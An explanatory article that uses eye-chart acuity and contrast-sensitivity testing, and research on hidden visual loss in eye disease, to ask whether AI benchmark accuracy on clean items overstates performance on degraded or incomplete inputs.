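# Eye charts and AI benchmarks: does headline accuracy overstate how AI systems perform when the signal is weak?

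## What do an acuity chart, a contrast test and a benchmark score each measure?

Visual acuity is the finest detail a person can resolve. Opticians normally measure it with black letters on a white chart, and for many people it is the only number they learn about their eyesight. Contrast sensitivity describes how faint something can become against its background before a person loses sight of it. Someone with good acuity and poor contrast sensitivity can read the bottom line of the chart and still miss a kerb at dusk or a grey car in fog.

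AI developers also rely on one kind of test to compare systems: the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark items are typically clear and complete, such as a sharp photograph or a correctly spelled question. People then use the systems on blurred photographs, audio from bad phone lines and half-finished requests. Whether a high score on clear, complete items overstates performance on degraded or incomplete ones is an empirical question, but we can't state it precisely until we know what each test measures.

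### How small: the letter chart

In 1861 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders proposed a formula for "sharpness of vision", and a year later his co-worker Herman Snellen published a letter chart that used it. *The Historical Evolution of Visual Acuity Measurement* (Colenbrander, 2001) explains that Donders compared patients with a "standard eye" that can recognise letters 5 arcminutes high. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree of visual angle, so the letter's physical size depends on its distance from the eye. A patient who needs letters twice as large as the standard eye does has an acuity of 1/2, and one who needs them ten times as large has an acuity of 1/10.

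Snellen's advantage was this external standard. Eduard von Jaeger's reading samples of 1854 had also spread quickly, but his numbers were only the item numbers in the catalogue of Vienna's State Printing House. Later imitators had nothing to calibrate against, so print of the same size can be marked 4 on one card and 7 on another.

In an acuity fraction such as 20/40, the top number is the test distance and the bottom number is the distance at which a standard eye could read the same letter. A person with 20/40 vision has to stand 20 feet from a letter that the standard eye can read at 40 feet. At 20/20, the smallest legible letter spans 5 arcminutes and its strokes span 1. 20/20 is a lower standard than its reputation suggests. Snellen picked a level that normal eyes recognise easily, and in the data that Colenbrander assembled, normal vision does not fall to 20/20 until the age of 60 or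 70.

Researchers tend to prefer logMAR, the base-10 logarithm of the minimum angle of resolution (the smallest detail, in arcminutes, that the person can make out). Lower scores are better, and vision sharper than the standard gives a negative score.

| Snellen, feet | Snellen, metres | Smallest detail | logMAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/10 | 6/3 | 0.5 arcminutes | −0.3 |
| 20/20 | 6/6 | 1 arcminute | 0 |
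| 20/40 | 6/12 | 2 arcminutes | 0.3 |
| 20/200 | 6/60 | 10 arcminutes | 1.0 |

The charts that use this scale are based on a 1976 design by Ian Bailey and Jan Lovie. Every line has five letters, and the letters shrink by a constant ratio from line to line, so each line counts for 0.1 on the scale and each letter for 0.02.

### How faint: the contrast chart

Contrast is a difference in luminance, roughly the amount of light that a surface sends towards the eye. Rosa and Aleci (2022), in *Psychophysics in the ophthalmological practice*, give the two usual formulas:

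Weber contrast = (object luminance − background luminance) / background luminance

Michelson contrast = (maximum luminance − minimum luminance) / (maximum luminance + minimum luminance)

Weber's formula suits a letter on a plain page (for a dark letter the result is negative, and people drop the sign). Michelson's suits stripes, where neither shade is obviously the background. For a pale grey letter with a luminance of 82.3 candelas per square metre on a page at 85, the Weber contrast is 3.2% and the Michelson contrast is 1.6%. A contrast figure for a faint target is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two unless the formula is given.

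The letters on an ordinary acuity chart have a Weber contrast of 90% or more, according to *Psychophysics in the ophthalmological practice*. The examiner varies their size and keeps their contrast near the maximum. On the Pelli-Robson chart, which dates from 1988, the letters are all the same size but decrease in contrast. *The Pelli-Robson Chart* (Pelli and Robson, 2013) describes the procedure. The letters are arranged in triplets, two to a line, and each triplet is fainter than the last. The patient stands about a metre away and must keep guessing, even when convinced that nothing is there, until they get two of the three letters in a triplet wrong. The faintest triplet with two letters right determines the score. For patients puzzled by the test, Pelli and Robson suggest explaining that "in everyday life we don't just look at small black objects".

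The contrast test depends very little on sharpness of vision because its letters are so large. *Measuring the Contrast Sensitivity Function in Non-Neovascular and Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration* reports that they are 4.8 cm tall, equivalent to a 20/650 line when viewed from one metre. That is more than thirty times the size a person with 20/20 vision needs. The letters' contrast falls from 100% at the top of the chart to 0.56%, in steps of 0.15 log units.

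The contrast threshold is the lowest contrast the patient can see. Its reciprocal is contrast sensitivity, so better eyes get higher numbers. The base-10 logarithm of contrast sensitivity is logCS, the figure on the scoring sheet. Pelli and Robson convert a score s back to a threshold c with c = 1/10ˢ. A logCS of 1.50 means a threshold of 1/31.6, or about 3.2%, which is the contrast of the pale grey letter in the example above. A score of 1.00 means 10%, and 2.00 means 1%. *Assessing the impact of glazing and window shade systems on view clarity*, a study of how well people see through windows, treats 2.0 as normal, 1.5 or less as visual impairment and 1.0 or less as disability. A single test has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so a difference of one triplet between two patients is, on its own, weak evidence that their contrast sensitivity differs.

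### Two curves

The Pelli-Robson chart tests one size of letter. A fuller measurement uses gratings, which are patterns of soft-edged light and dark stripes, and finds the contrast threshold separately for broad, medium and fine stripes. Fineness is measured in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs that fit into one degree of visual angle. A thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees, so a grating of 3 cycles per degree would put about six pairs across it.

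The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) plots sensitivity against the fineness of the stripes. The curve looks like a lopsided hill, with broad stripes on the left and fine stripes on the right, and only patterns that fall under it are visible. The US National Research Council's *Emergent Techniques for Assessment of Visual Performance* (1985) puts the peak at around 2 to 5 cycles per degree. Sensitivity falls gradually for broader stripes and steeply for finer ones, until the stripes are so fine that even full black-and-white contrast is only just enough to make them visible.

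Acuity corresponds to the bottom of that right-hand slope. The National Research Council estimates that recognising the letters on the 20/20 line depends on detail at roughly 18 to 30 cycles per degree. Thresholds for gratings that differ in fineness by more than a factor of about two are statistically independent, so a letter-chart score is a poor guide to contrast sensitivity along the rest of the curve.

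The other curve is the psychometric function, which relates the strength of a signal to the probability that the observer detects or identifies it. Imagine showing someone the same letter hundreds of times at different contrasts and plotting the percentage of right answers. At very low contrast the line runs flat along the level of pure guessing. Then it climbs in an S shape and flattens out again near 100%. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) writes it in the standard form:

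p = γ + (1 − γ − κ) × F(t; α, β)

Here p is the probability of a correct answer and t is the strength of the signal. F is the S-shaped part, which rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate γ is the curve's lower limit. In a task with a fixed number of options, it is one divided by that number, as Wichmann and Hill explain in *The Psychometric Function II*. The lapse rate κ is the error rate that remains however strong the signal gets, for instance because of inattention. The threshold α sets where on the signal scale the curve rises, and β sets how gradual the rise is. With four options and a lapse rate of 2%, the curve rises from 25% to 98%, with its midpoint at 61.5%.

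The ceiling and the threshold can change independently. In the model from *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, raising the reward for a correct answer reduces lapses and steepens the curve, but in the symmetric case the threshold stays roughly the same. Two observers can therefore perform equally well on strong signals but very differently on weak ones.

### What a benchmark score averages over

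*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets, together with a metric, that a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The metric summarizes successes and failures on individual outputs as a single number. The test data should be separate from the training data, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) includes this condition in its definition of a testing dataset.

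The most common metric is accuracy, the proportion of items a system gets right. A model that answers 900 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly has an accuracy of 90%, whether the questions it misses are easy or hard. The same average can therefore reflect different patterns of failure. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a group of language models that averaged about 83% on each of two tasks: solving word problems about small tables and judging whether logical arguments were valid. The models' results varied less across repeats of the same question on the table problems than on the logical arguments, but more from one question to the next.

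*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the source of that example, also distinguishes two meanings of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the set, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A question with a third of its words misspelled, or a photograph taken through a wet windscreen, may not count as similar, in which case neither measure covers it. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) states that a task that maps directly onto a real use makes a suitable benchmark only if its data are representative enough of what the systems would encounter in that use.

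So a clean score (accuracy on the original, legible, fully specified items) is a different kind of measure from either clinical one. Acuity and contrast sensitivity are both thresholds. The examiner makes the task harder until the patient fails and reports the point of failure, in arcminutes or in percent contrast. A benchmark tester usually leaves the signal at full strength and reports how often the system succeeds. Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) argued for thresholds in *Psychlab*, which describes a simulated psychology laboratory they built at DeepMind for testing AI agents. If a job requires an agent to tell apart objects down to a certain size, they reasoned, its measured acuity shows whether it is a candidate, and its average reward does not. A benchmark percentage is closer to one of Jaeger's catalogue numbers than to Snellen's fraction, because 90% on one benchmark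 may have nothing in common with 90% on another.

Researchers can measure thresholds in AI systems. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured them in vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, by asking the models whether they could see a pattern.

### Three kinds of low-signal input

Fading letters are one clean way to weaken a signal. AI systems meet messier ones, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

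Testing AI systems on degraded images and sound, such as pictures obscured by fog, blur or darkness, or a voice under traffic noise, is the closest equivalent to an eye clinic's tests. The relevant information is physically weak, and the tester can usually adjust its strength along a scale.

Text can be noisy or cluttered even when every character is sharp. Some characters may be wrong, as in a message full of typing errors, or the one relevant sentence may sit among forty irrelevant pages. Testers can count the errors or the pages, but it is less clear that ten misspellings are twice as bad as five.

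Ambiguous or missing information is even less like a faint signal. Suppose someone tells an AI assistant to book "the usual flight" and the assistant has no record of earlier flights. The input does not contain the answer even faintly, so greater sensitivity would not recover it. The assistant should notice that information is missing and ask for it. A system could be very bad at this even if it is excellent at reading images obscured by fog.

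### Drop, dissociation, added prediction

The suspicion that clean scores hide something can mean three different things, each harder to establish than the last.

The weakest version is a drop: the clean score minus the score on low-signal versions of the same items. Take two invented models that both score 90% on clean images. On degraded copies of the same images, model A scores 88% and model B scores 70%. The drops are 2 points and 20 points. (With only 100 images, A's drop would be smaller than the sampling error on either of its scores, which is about 3 points.)

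A drop in performance alone does not reveal a hidden deficit, because every observer does worse with less signal. Pelli and Robson tell patients not to be discouraged by the bottom of the chart, since everyone finds those letters difficult. They also point out that a fogged window that halves contrast lowers anyone's logCS by 0.3, or one line of the chart, whether their score is good or bad.

Suppose two people look through that window. One has a logCS of 1.95, which is a threshold of about 1.1%, and the other has 1.50, or about 3.2%. In clear air, both can see a stone step with a contrast of 5%. When fog cuts its contrast to 2.5%, only the first person can. If the step's contrast is 2% instead, only the first person sees it in clear air, and neither sees it in fog, where its contrast falls to 1%. A tester who used only the fainter step would record a drop for the person with better contrast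 sensitivity and no drop for the other. The size of a drop depends on the observer, how hard the items were to begin with, and how much signal the tester took away.

A dissociation is a difference in low-signal performance between people or systems with equal clean scores. Models A and B show an 18-point dissociation. This is stronger evidence than B's drop alone because A acts as a control. If B were the only model tested, its 70% might mean that the degraded images had lost the information needed to answer. A's 88% on the same images shows that most of them still contained it. The National Research Council also used the word "dissociation" for the clinical case. Researchers first established that case in patients with brain lesions who complained of blurred vision although their acuity was 0.5 (20/40) or better.

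Even a large dissociation may not matter to anyone. If B fails because of a kind of speckle that the tester's software produces but no camera does, the gap between the models is real and repeatable but useless to a buyer. The most demanding version is therefore added prediction, which is how much better we can predict real-life performance by using a low-signal score alongside the clean score. Measuring this takes a good number of systems, not just two, with both scores for each and an independent record of how well each one did in actual use. If clean and low-signal scores rise and fall together across those systems, the second test adds little, however far every system's score drops.

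Eye researchers had to consider whether their tests predict performance on real tasks long before AI evaluators did. In 1985, a National Research Council working group concluded that the contrast sensitivity function had "potential" for predicting how people perform on real visual tasks, and that finding out whether it does would take considerably more research.

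## What vision loss can a normal acuity score hide?

Acuity marks only the fine-detail end of the contrast sensitivity curve. *Assessment of visual function under various lighting conditions* found that, among older drivers, the position of that end point correlated at −0.96 with separately measured acuity. The whole curve therefore more or less gives the acuity score. But an acuity score can miss a large loss of sensitivity to coarse and medium patterns, because the end point can barely move when that sensitivity falls.

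### Sliding the curve

Chung and Legge (2016), in *Comparing the Shape of Contrast Sensitivity Functions for Normal and Low Vision*, measured the curves of five people with normal sight and 20 with low vision (impairment that glasses cannot correct). They fitted one curve to the normal data, then tried to match each low-vision observer by sliding it along the two axes without changing its shape. The results agreed closely with those from fitting each person a new curve whose shape could vary. To a good approximation, a low-vision curve is a normal curve shifted down, left or both.

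Thompson, Legge and colleagues (2017), in *Simulating visibility under reduced acuity and contrast sensitivity*, give the formula, which is a lopsided parabola on logarithmic axes:

log S = log P − w² × (log f − log F)²

S is the sensitivity to a pattern of f cycles per degree, P is the peak sensitivity and F is the fineness at which the peak occurs. The constant w sets the steepness: 0.68 for patterns coarser than F and 1.28 for finer ones. A pattern that needs full contrast has a sensitivity of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Setting log S to 0 on the fine side gives the finest visible pattern, C:

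log C = log F + √(log P) / 1.28

Suppose a disease shifts the curve sideways until F has halved. C halves too, so the patient needs letters twice as large, and 20/20 becomes 20/40. P has not changed, so large faint letters are as easy to see as before.

If the curve moves straight down, C falls proportionally less than P, because P affects C only through a logarithm and then a square root. Thompson and colleagues put the normal peak at 199, equivalent to a Pelli-Robson score of 2.0. If P halves, C falls by only 17%, which worsens acuity by 0.08 logMAR, or four letters on a chart with five letters per line. If P falls to 19, a Pelli-Robson score of 1.0, C halves. A tenfold loss of contrast sensitivity therefore lowers the acuity score as much as a twofold loss of sharpness, and someone who started with exceptional 20/10 vision would still read the 20/20 line.

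Xiong, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating Visibility and Reading Performance in Low Vision*, tried both movements on real observers. They filtered digital eye charts to mimic what a person with a displaced curve would see, then tested 36 young adults with normal sight on them. A selection of the results:

| Simulated change to the curve | Acuity (logMAR) | Contrast sensitivity (logCS) |
|---|---|---|
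| None | −0.09 | 2.13 |
| Down, to 36% of normal sensitivity | −0.12 | 1.70 |
| Down, to 9% | −0.02 | 1.10 |
| Down, to 1% | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Sideways, to a quarter of normal fineness | 0.25 | 2.11 |
| Sideways, to an eighth | 0.64 | 2.06 |

With sensitivity at 9% of normal, the volunteers lost more than one log unit of contrast sensitivity but only three or four letters of acuity. Acuity fell even less than Chung and Legge's formula predicts because the filters used a different normal curve, which drops more steeply for fine detail. The unfiltered acuity was also 0.15 logMAR worse than the model expected, which may have masked part of the loss. The square root implies that each further fall in peak sensitivity reduces acuity more than the one before, and acuity did suffer when sensitivity reached 1% of normal.

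Poor acuity can lower a contrast chart score even when peak contrast sensitivity is unchanged. When the filters shifted the simulated curve sideways until acuity reached 1.55 logMAR, the contrast score dropped to 0.69, although the curve's peak was just as high. From one metre, the large Pelli-Robson letters are about the smallest size these observers could read, so they could hardly make them out at any contrast.

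### Dents in the curve

Some people with multiple sclerosis complain of poor vision although they score 20/20. In *Visual acuity and contrast sensitivity in multiple sclerosis-hidden visual loss*, Regan, Silver and Murray (1977) named this problem "hidden visual loss" and proposed contrast sensitivity as an auxiliary diagnostic test. Regan, Bartol and colleagues, in *Spatial frequency discrimination in normal vision and in patients with multiple sclerosis*, summarise the earlier finding that some patients lost sensitivity to coarse or medium patterns, or both, but not to fine ones. They thought "distortion" described this better than "blurring".

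That curve has a dip, so shifting a normal curve can't reproduce it. The dip can be any depth without changing the acuity score.

In *Evaluation of contrast sensitivity measurements after retrobulbar optic neuritis in Multiple Sclerosis*, Owidzka, Wilczynski and Omulecki (2014) list loss confined to coarse patterns as one of the two rarest kinds of contrast sensitivity loss after optic neuritis, an inflammation of the optic nerve that often accompanies multiple sclerosis. Their own patients had a general loss. They compared 33 eyes that had an average acuity of 0.97 (1.0 is 20/20), at least six months after the inflammation, with 49 healthy eyes. In daylight conditions without glare, the patients' average sensitivity was between 40% and 68% of the controls', depending on the fineness of the pattern, and the biggest proportional loss was at the finest one, 18 cycles per degree.

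The controls were on average 11 years older, which should have made the gap smaller if anything. But the study provides weaker evidence about how the loss affects patients. Owidzka and colleagues suggest that the loss may explain complaints about poor vision, yet they included only patients without visual symptoms.

A more striking dent shows up in Stargardt disease, an inherited disorder that damages the centre of the retina. Alahmadi, Omari and colleagues (2018), in *Contrast sensitivity deficits in patients with mutation-proven inherited retinal degenerations*, measured 30 eyes of 17 patients, all with an acuity of 20/40 or better. Twelve patients had rod-cone dystrophy, in which the retina's light-sensitive cells degenerate, three had Stargardt disease and two had Best disease, another disorder of the central retina. The mean logCS at each fineness was:

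| Cycles per degree | Healthy controls | Rod-cone dystrophy | Stargardt disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.19 |
| 1.5 | 1.73 | 1.56 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.77 | 1.54 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 1.60 | 1.27 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 18 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

At 3 cycles per degree, the Stargardt patients needed a contrast of about 14%, against 3% for those with rod-cone dystrophy and under 2% for the controls. The gap between the two patient groups widens to 0.82 log units at 6 cycles per degree and almost closes at 18, close to the limit that acuity measures. The two groups' acuities did not differ significantly. We would expect this pattern if contrast sensitivity can differ between patients with similar acuity, but the data come from three people. Alahmadi and colleagues say the sample is too small for conclusions about how the diseases differ. The gap may also narrow at 18 cycles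 per degree simply because neither group had much sensitivity left to lose.

The comparison with healthy controls involves more people but is harder to interpret, because the groups differed in acuity as well as in contrast sensitivity. The controls averaged 20/16 and the patients 20/25.

If dents are rare, an acuity score and one letter-contrast score should be enough to reconstruct a person's whole curve. Thurman, Davey and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting individual contrast sensitivity functions from acuity and letter contrast sensitivity measurements*, tested this with 43 people and three commercial tests of the full curve. They shifted a standard curve horizontally to fit each person's acuity and vertically to fit the letter score. The typical error was 0.14 to 0.23 log units, depending on the test, which is similar to the difference of 0.11 to 0.25 between two runs of the same test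 on the same person. So for most of these people, a letter-contrast chart could supply the one number missing from the eye chart. However, 29 of the 43 had no history of eye disease, and the other 14 had mainly mild cataract, glaucoma or macular degeneration, so we can't tell from this study whether the method would work for people with multiple sclerosis or Stargardt disease.

### How well does acuity predict the missing number?

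On average, standard acuity predicts other measures of vision fairly well. *The Relation Between Visual Acuity and Other Spatial Vision Measures*, a 2001 paper from the Smith-Kettlewell Eye Research Institute in San Francisco, covers 900 older people living in the community. Correlations between standard acuity and the other measures, which included contrast sensitivity, acuity for low-contrast letters and acuity in glare, ranged from 0.68 to 0.91. But when the researchers used acuity to predict an individual's other scores, many predictions were off by much more than the tests' repeatability could explain.

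Those two results are compatible. Even with a correlation of 0.91, the scatter around the prediction is 41% as wide as the original spread of scores, and with a correlation of 0.68 it is 73% as wide. A sample that ranges from excellent to very poor sight will also produce a high correlation, because people at one extreme do well on both measures and people at the other do badly on both, even if acuity predicts little of the difference between people in the middle. These 900 people were aged 58 to 102 and kept their high-contrast acuity reasonably well into very old age, but a large portion of them had significant impairments when the testers reduced the contrast or the light, or introduced glare.

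The best evidence on separate diseases comes from Xiong, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Relationship Between Acuity and Contrast Sensitivity*. They pooled records from 1,113 people who had taken both a modern letter chart test and the Pelli-Robson test. The last column of the table covers only eyes with acuity better than 20/40, and compares them with healthy eyes after adjusting for age and the remaining differences in acuity.

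| Group | People | Correlation between acuity and contrast scores | logCS lost per 1.0 logMAR of acuity lost | logCS deficit at near-normal acuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy eyes | 244 | −0.34 | – | – |
| Cataract | 450 | −0.43 | 0.22 | none |
| Glaucoma | 100 | −0.50 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 232 | −0.68 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Retinitis pigmentosa | 87 | −0.78 | 0.97 | 0.23 |

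(The correlations are negative because better eyes have lower logMAR scores and higher logCS scores.)

Across the four diseases, stronger correlations tend to go with larger hidden losses, so a weak correlation is not a sign of a large hidden loss. Cataract has the weakest correlation and no hidden loss, while retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited degeneration of the retina, has the strongest correlation and the largest hidden loss. The cataract patients' contrast scores had a standard deviation of only 0.12, about the same as the noise in a single Pelli-Robson test, so there was little real variation for acuity to predict.

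The slopes are more informative, and they fit the way the contrast sensitivity curve shifts. Here the slope is the log contrast sensitivity lost per logMAR of acuity lost. In the filtered-chart experiment, a purely sideways shift worsened the volunteers' acuity by 1.06 logMAR and lowered their contrast scores by 0.20, a slope of about 0.19. The slope in cataract is similar, and there the curve seems mostly to shift left. For a purely downward shift, Chung and Legge's formula gives a slope of more than 3, because the first tenfold loss of contrast sensitivity worsens acuity by only 0.3 logMAR. Even the slope in retinitis pigmentosa, 0.97, is far below that. On average its curve moves diagonally, so the acuity chart detects part of the loss.

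Differences in contrast sensitivity between diseases become large once acuity is poor. Regression equations fitted by Xiong and colleagues predict that a 70-year-old with cataract who can just read the 20/200 line should see large letters at a contrast of about 4%, while one with retinitis pigmentosa and the same acuity should need 38%. The cataract figure is an extrapolation, since few patients in that group had acuity close to 20/200. Xiong and colleagues point out that contrast sensitivity can be estimated reasonably well from acuity in macular degeneration and retinitis pigmentosa, so a reader who also knows the diagnosis can infer some of the loss that the acuity score alone hides.

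### Normal acuity covers a wide range

Some of what looks like hidden loss may be unnoticed acuity loss. Healthy eyes usually see better than 20/20 until late in life, so a patient could decline from 20/12 to 20/20, still pass the eye test, and do badly on a contrast test for the same reason. The multiple sclerosis study is open to this objection because its acuity scores stopped at 1.0. The comparison between inherited retinal disease and healthy controls is open to it too.

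Earlier studies had found contrast deficits in early cataract. Xiong and colleagues also found a deficit when they compared raw scores, but it disappeared once they adjusted for age and acuity.

The same doubt arises over keratoconus, a disease in which the cornea thins and bulges into a cone. In its early stages, the area under the contrast sensitivity curve shrinks while letter acuity stays relatively intact. *Structure-Function Relationship in Keratoconus* considers the possibility that acuity is declining too, but is measured too coarsely to show it. The fine-detail end of the patients' curves showed no such plateau, which supports this explanation. Another possibility is that patients learn to interpret slightly blurred letters, which would keep their chart scores up without helping them detect faint patterns.

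A coarse chart would also make a downward shift harder to detect. By the formula, halving the peak lowers the score by four letters, so an examiner who records only complete lines could miss the change.

### How large is the hidden loss, and in whom?

The average loss is small in the common eye diseases. A healthy eye in Xiong and colleagues' near-normal group could read letters at a contrast of about 2.2%. A deficit of 0.07 or 0.08, as in glaucoma and macular degeneration, raises that to about 2.6%. That difference is less than two letters on the Pelli-Robson chart, too little to detect reliably in one patient with one test. Retinitis pigmentosa raises the required contrast to 3.7%. After optic neuritis, the multiple sclerosis patients needed roughly one and a half to two and a half times as much contrast as the controls. The Stargardt patients needed about eight times as much at 3 cycles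 per degree, although part of that gap reflects their poorer acuity.

The cataract result applies only to tests without glare. Xiong and colleagues' data came from sessions that avoided glare, which is a particular problem for people with cataracts.

The hidden loss in diabetes is probably among the smaller ones. Ghenciu, Andrei and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Sensitivity Impairment in Diabetic Retinopathy*, reviewed studies published since 2000 and found reports of reduced contrast sensitivity in people with diabetes who had normal acuity and no visible retinal damage. They describe the deficits as often subtle and sometimes limited to patterns of certain sizes. In one study, contrast sensitivity was lower in patients who had had diabetes for longer or whose blood sugar was less well controlled, which makes it less likely that the difference between people with and without diabetes was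 due to chance. But the studies used different charts and lighting, so their results are hard to combine.

The prevalence of these hidden losses is harder to estimate than their size. Owidzka and colleagues cite estimates that 60 to 80% of people with multiple sclerosis have reduced contrast sensitivity, but only some of those have normal acuity. The averages for the other diseases don't show how many patients are affected. A mean deficit of 0.08 could mean that every patient has lost a little, or that one in five has lost 0.4, enough to need two and a half times the contrast. Xiong and colleagues also drew on volunteers from earlier studies, who may not be typical patients, and had no information on subtypes such as wet and dry macular degeneration.

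There is some evidence that contrast deficits are not a dependable sign of eye disease in the wider population. University of Michigan researchers examined the eyes of 1,159 people and checked whether contrast sensitivity could identify those with eye disease. It had some merit but was unreliable, according to Review Education Group's *contrast sensitivity not an effective disease screening tool*.

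## Does contrast sensitivity predict everyday difficulty better than acuity?

In May 2026, Shu Xu and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a study in JAMA Ophthalmology of 4,475 people aged 65 or over on Medicare, the US public health insurance program. They found that older people start to report trouble seeing at a contrast sensitivity of 1.60 logCS. Someone with that score needs a contrast of about 2.5% to read a large letter, compared with 1.9% for the average participant, who scored 1.72.

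### What people report

AJMC's *Functional Threshold of Contrast Sensitivity Provides Benchmark for Visual Disability* (2026) describes the method. Interviewers tested each person's vision on a tablet in 2022 and again in 2023. Each time they also asked about seeing a television across the room, reading newspaper print and recognising someone across the street. Anyone who had difficulty with at least one of these counted as visually disabled. Sorting people by their two answers gives four groups:

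| Reported difficulty | Share of people | Mean logCS |
|---|---|---|
| In neither year | 88% | 1.74 |
| In 2023 only | 4.4% | 1.62, falling to 1.55 |
| In 2022 only | 4.1% | 1.59, rising to 1.65 |
| In both years | 3.8% | 1.39 |

On average, participants who developed difficulty fell from above 1.60 to below it, and those who recovered rose from below it to above it. But this threshold is hard to apply to one patient, because it is only 0.12 below the average participant's score and the random error in a single Pelli-Robson test is about 0.11.

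Contrast sensitivity also predicts later difficulty only weakly. For each 0.1 logCS lower a person scored at the first test, the odds of developing difficulty within the year were 1.12 times as high. Someone with half the contrast sensitivity (0.3 logCS lower) would therefore have about 40% higher odds, which would raise a 4.4% risk to roughly 6%. An odds ratio for contrast sensitivity alone also can't show that it predicts difficulty better than acuity does.

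A threshold based on self-report marks the point at which people notice and mention a problem, which many never do. *Concordance between Self-Reported Visual Difficulty and Objective Visual Impairment* (2024) compared answers with test results for 4,999 people in the same national survey. Only 15.8% of those with measurably impaired acuity or contrast sensitivity reported difficulty. Among people with no measured impairment, those with symptoms of anxiety had three times the odds of reporting difficulty. The threshold also depends on the questions, and the interviewers asked about television and newsprint but not about steps at dusk or driving at night, where we would expect poor contrast sensitivity to cause the most trouble.

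*How Does Visual Impairment Affect Performance on Tasks of Everyday Life?* (2002), a paper by West, Rubin and colleagues from the Salisbury Eye Evaluation in Maryland, cites a finding that people with half the contrast sensitivity had three to five times the odds of reporting difficulty with everyday tasks, independent of acuity. The researchers in the University of Michigan press release *Faded letters, early warnings* (2026) are therefore mistaken when they consider their study the first to link contrast sensitivity directly to older adults' self-reported difficulties in daily life. It may still be the first to use self-reported difficulty in a national sample to set a cut-off.

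### What people can do

The Salisbury researchers also timed 2,520 residents aged 65 to 84 as they walked four metres, used stairs, put a key in a lock and dialled a rotary telephone. They tested how fast people read newsprint-sized text and how well they told faces apart. Acuity and contrast sensitivity were strongly correlated (0.81), yet each helped predict performance on every task after the researchers accounted for the other, except that acuity added nothing for stairs. This is good evidence that contrast sensitivity improves prediction beyond acuity alone, although all the tasks took place in bright indoor light and vision was only one of several influences on the results.

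Acuity predicts reading difficulty better than contrast sensitivity does. West and colleagues counted anyone who read fewer than 90 words a minute as disabled for reading. Among people with acuity worse than 20/40, a fairly mild loss, 90% read that slowly. Slow reading was as common only among people with contrast sensitivity scores of 0.55 or less, who need at least 28% contrast to read a letter.

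West and colleagues looked for a threshold like the one the Michigan team later proposed, and didn't find one. Performance declined gradually as acuity fell below about 20/20 and contrast sensitivity below about 1.85 logCS. Half of people counted as disabled at a contrast score of 1.4 for reading and about 0.9 for getting around, so West and colleagues called any single cut-off arbitrary. On this evidence, performance declines gradually through 1.60, and different questions would have produced a different cut-off.

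### Crashes

Four US studies of older drivers used crash records, which don't depend on drivers' opinions of their own eyesight, and reached different answers about contrast sensitivity. Owsley, in *Visual Information Capabilities of Older Drivers*, reports the first, a 2001 comparison of 274 drivers with cataract and 103 without. Rubin, Ng and colleagues (2007), in *A Prospective, Population-Based Study of the Role of Visual Impairment*, followed drivers from the Salisbury sample. Owsley, Swain and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Photopic and Mesopic Contrast Sensitivity in older drivers*, used recordings from cameras and sensors in people's own cars. Shaw, in *Older Drivers and Accidents*, summarises a 2021 study that used the same kind of recordings from 154 drivers. Xu, Ehrlich and De Lott (2026), in *Visual Impairment and Driving in Older Adults*, give that study's main result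 as a rate ratio close to 2.7.

In the table, a ratio of 1 means no difference in risk. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Study | Drivers | Events counted | Ratio for poor contrast sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 377, most with cataract | Officially recorded at-fault crashes in the previous five years | 7.86 (1.55–39.79) for scores of 1.25 or worse |
| 2007 | 1,801 from the general population | First officially recorded crash after the eye test, whoever was at fault | 1.25 (0.43–5.57) for each 0.3 logCS lost below 1.7 |
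| 2020, bright light | 844 from the general population | Crashes on video over one or two years | 0.80 (0.61–1.05) for the worst quarter |
| 2020, dim light | 854 from the same group | As above | 1.36 (1.06–1.72) for the worst quarter |
| 2021 | 154, most with eye disease | At-fault crashes and near-crashes on video over six months | About 2.7 for scores worse than 1.5 |

The first two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the cataract study, crashes were clearly linked only to severe loss in the worse eye, severe enough that the driver needs at least 5.6% contrast to read a large letter. The ratios for milder losses were also above 1, but their confidence intervals were too wide to rule out no effect. The Salisbury study had very few drivers with severe loss, as only 3.1% of its drivers, about 56 people, scored below 1.35 in their better eye. At the cohort's overall crash rate of 6.7%,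 we would expect about four of those 56 to crash, far too few to detect even a doubling of risk.

One weakness of the cataract result is that the researchers tested people's eyes after the crashes, sometimes up to five years later, and a cataract can get much worse in that time. The confidence interval is also wide, ranging from a modest increase in the odds to a fortyfold one.

Many people with poor contrast sensitivity had also stopped driving before researchers counted crashes. Among the Salisbury residents Rubin and colleagues classed as non-drivers, 14.5% scored below 1.35. The University of Michigan's *Off the road* reports that more than a quarter of older drivers with impaired vision stop within a year, compared with 12% of those with normal vision. Those who keep driving may be unusually careful or stay on roads they know.

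These comparisons also put acuity at a disadvantage. Neither the cataract study nor the Salisbury study found a link between acuity and crashes, but as Owsley points out, licensing authorities already use the letter chart to turn people away. Nearly all the remaining drivers have passed an acuity test, which can make acuity look useless for predicting their crashes. Licensing tests seldom cover contrast sensitivity, so drivers are more likely to span its full range.

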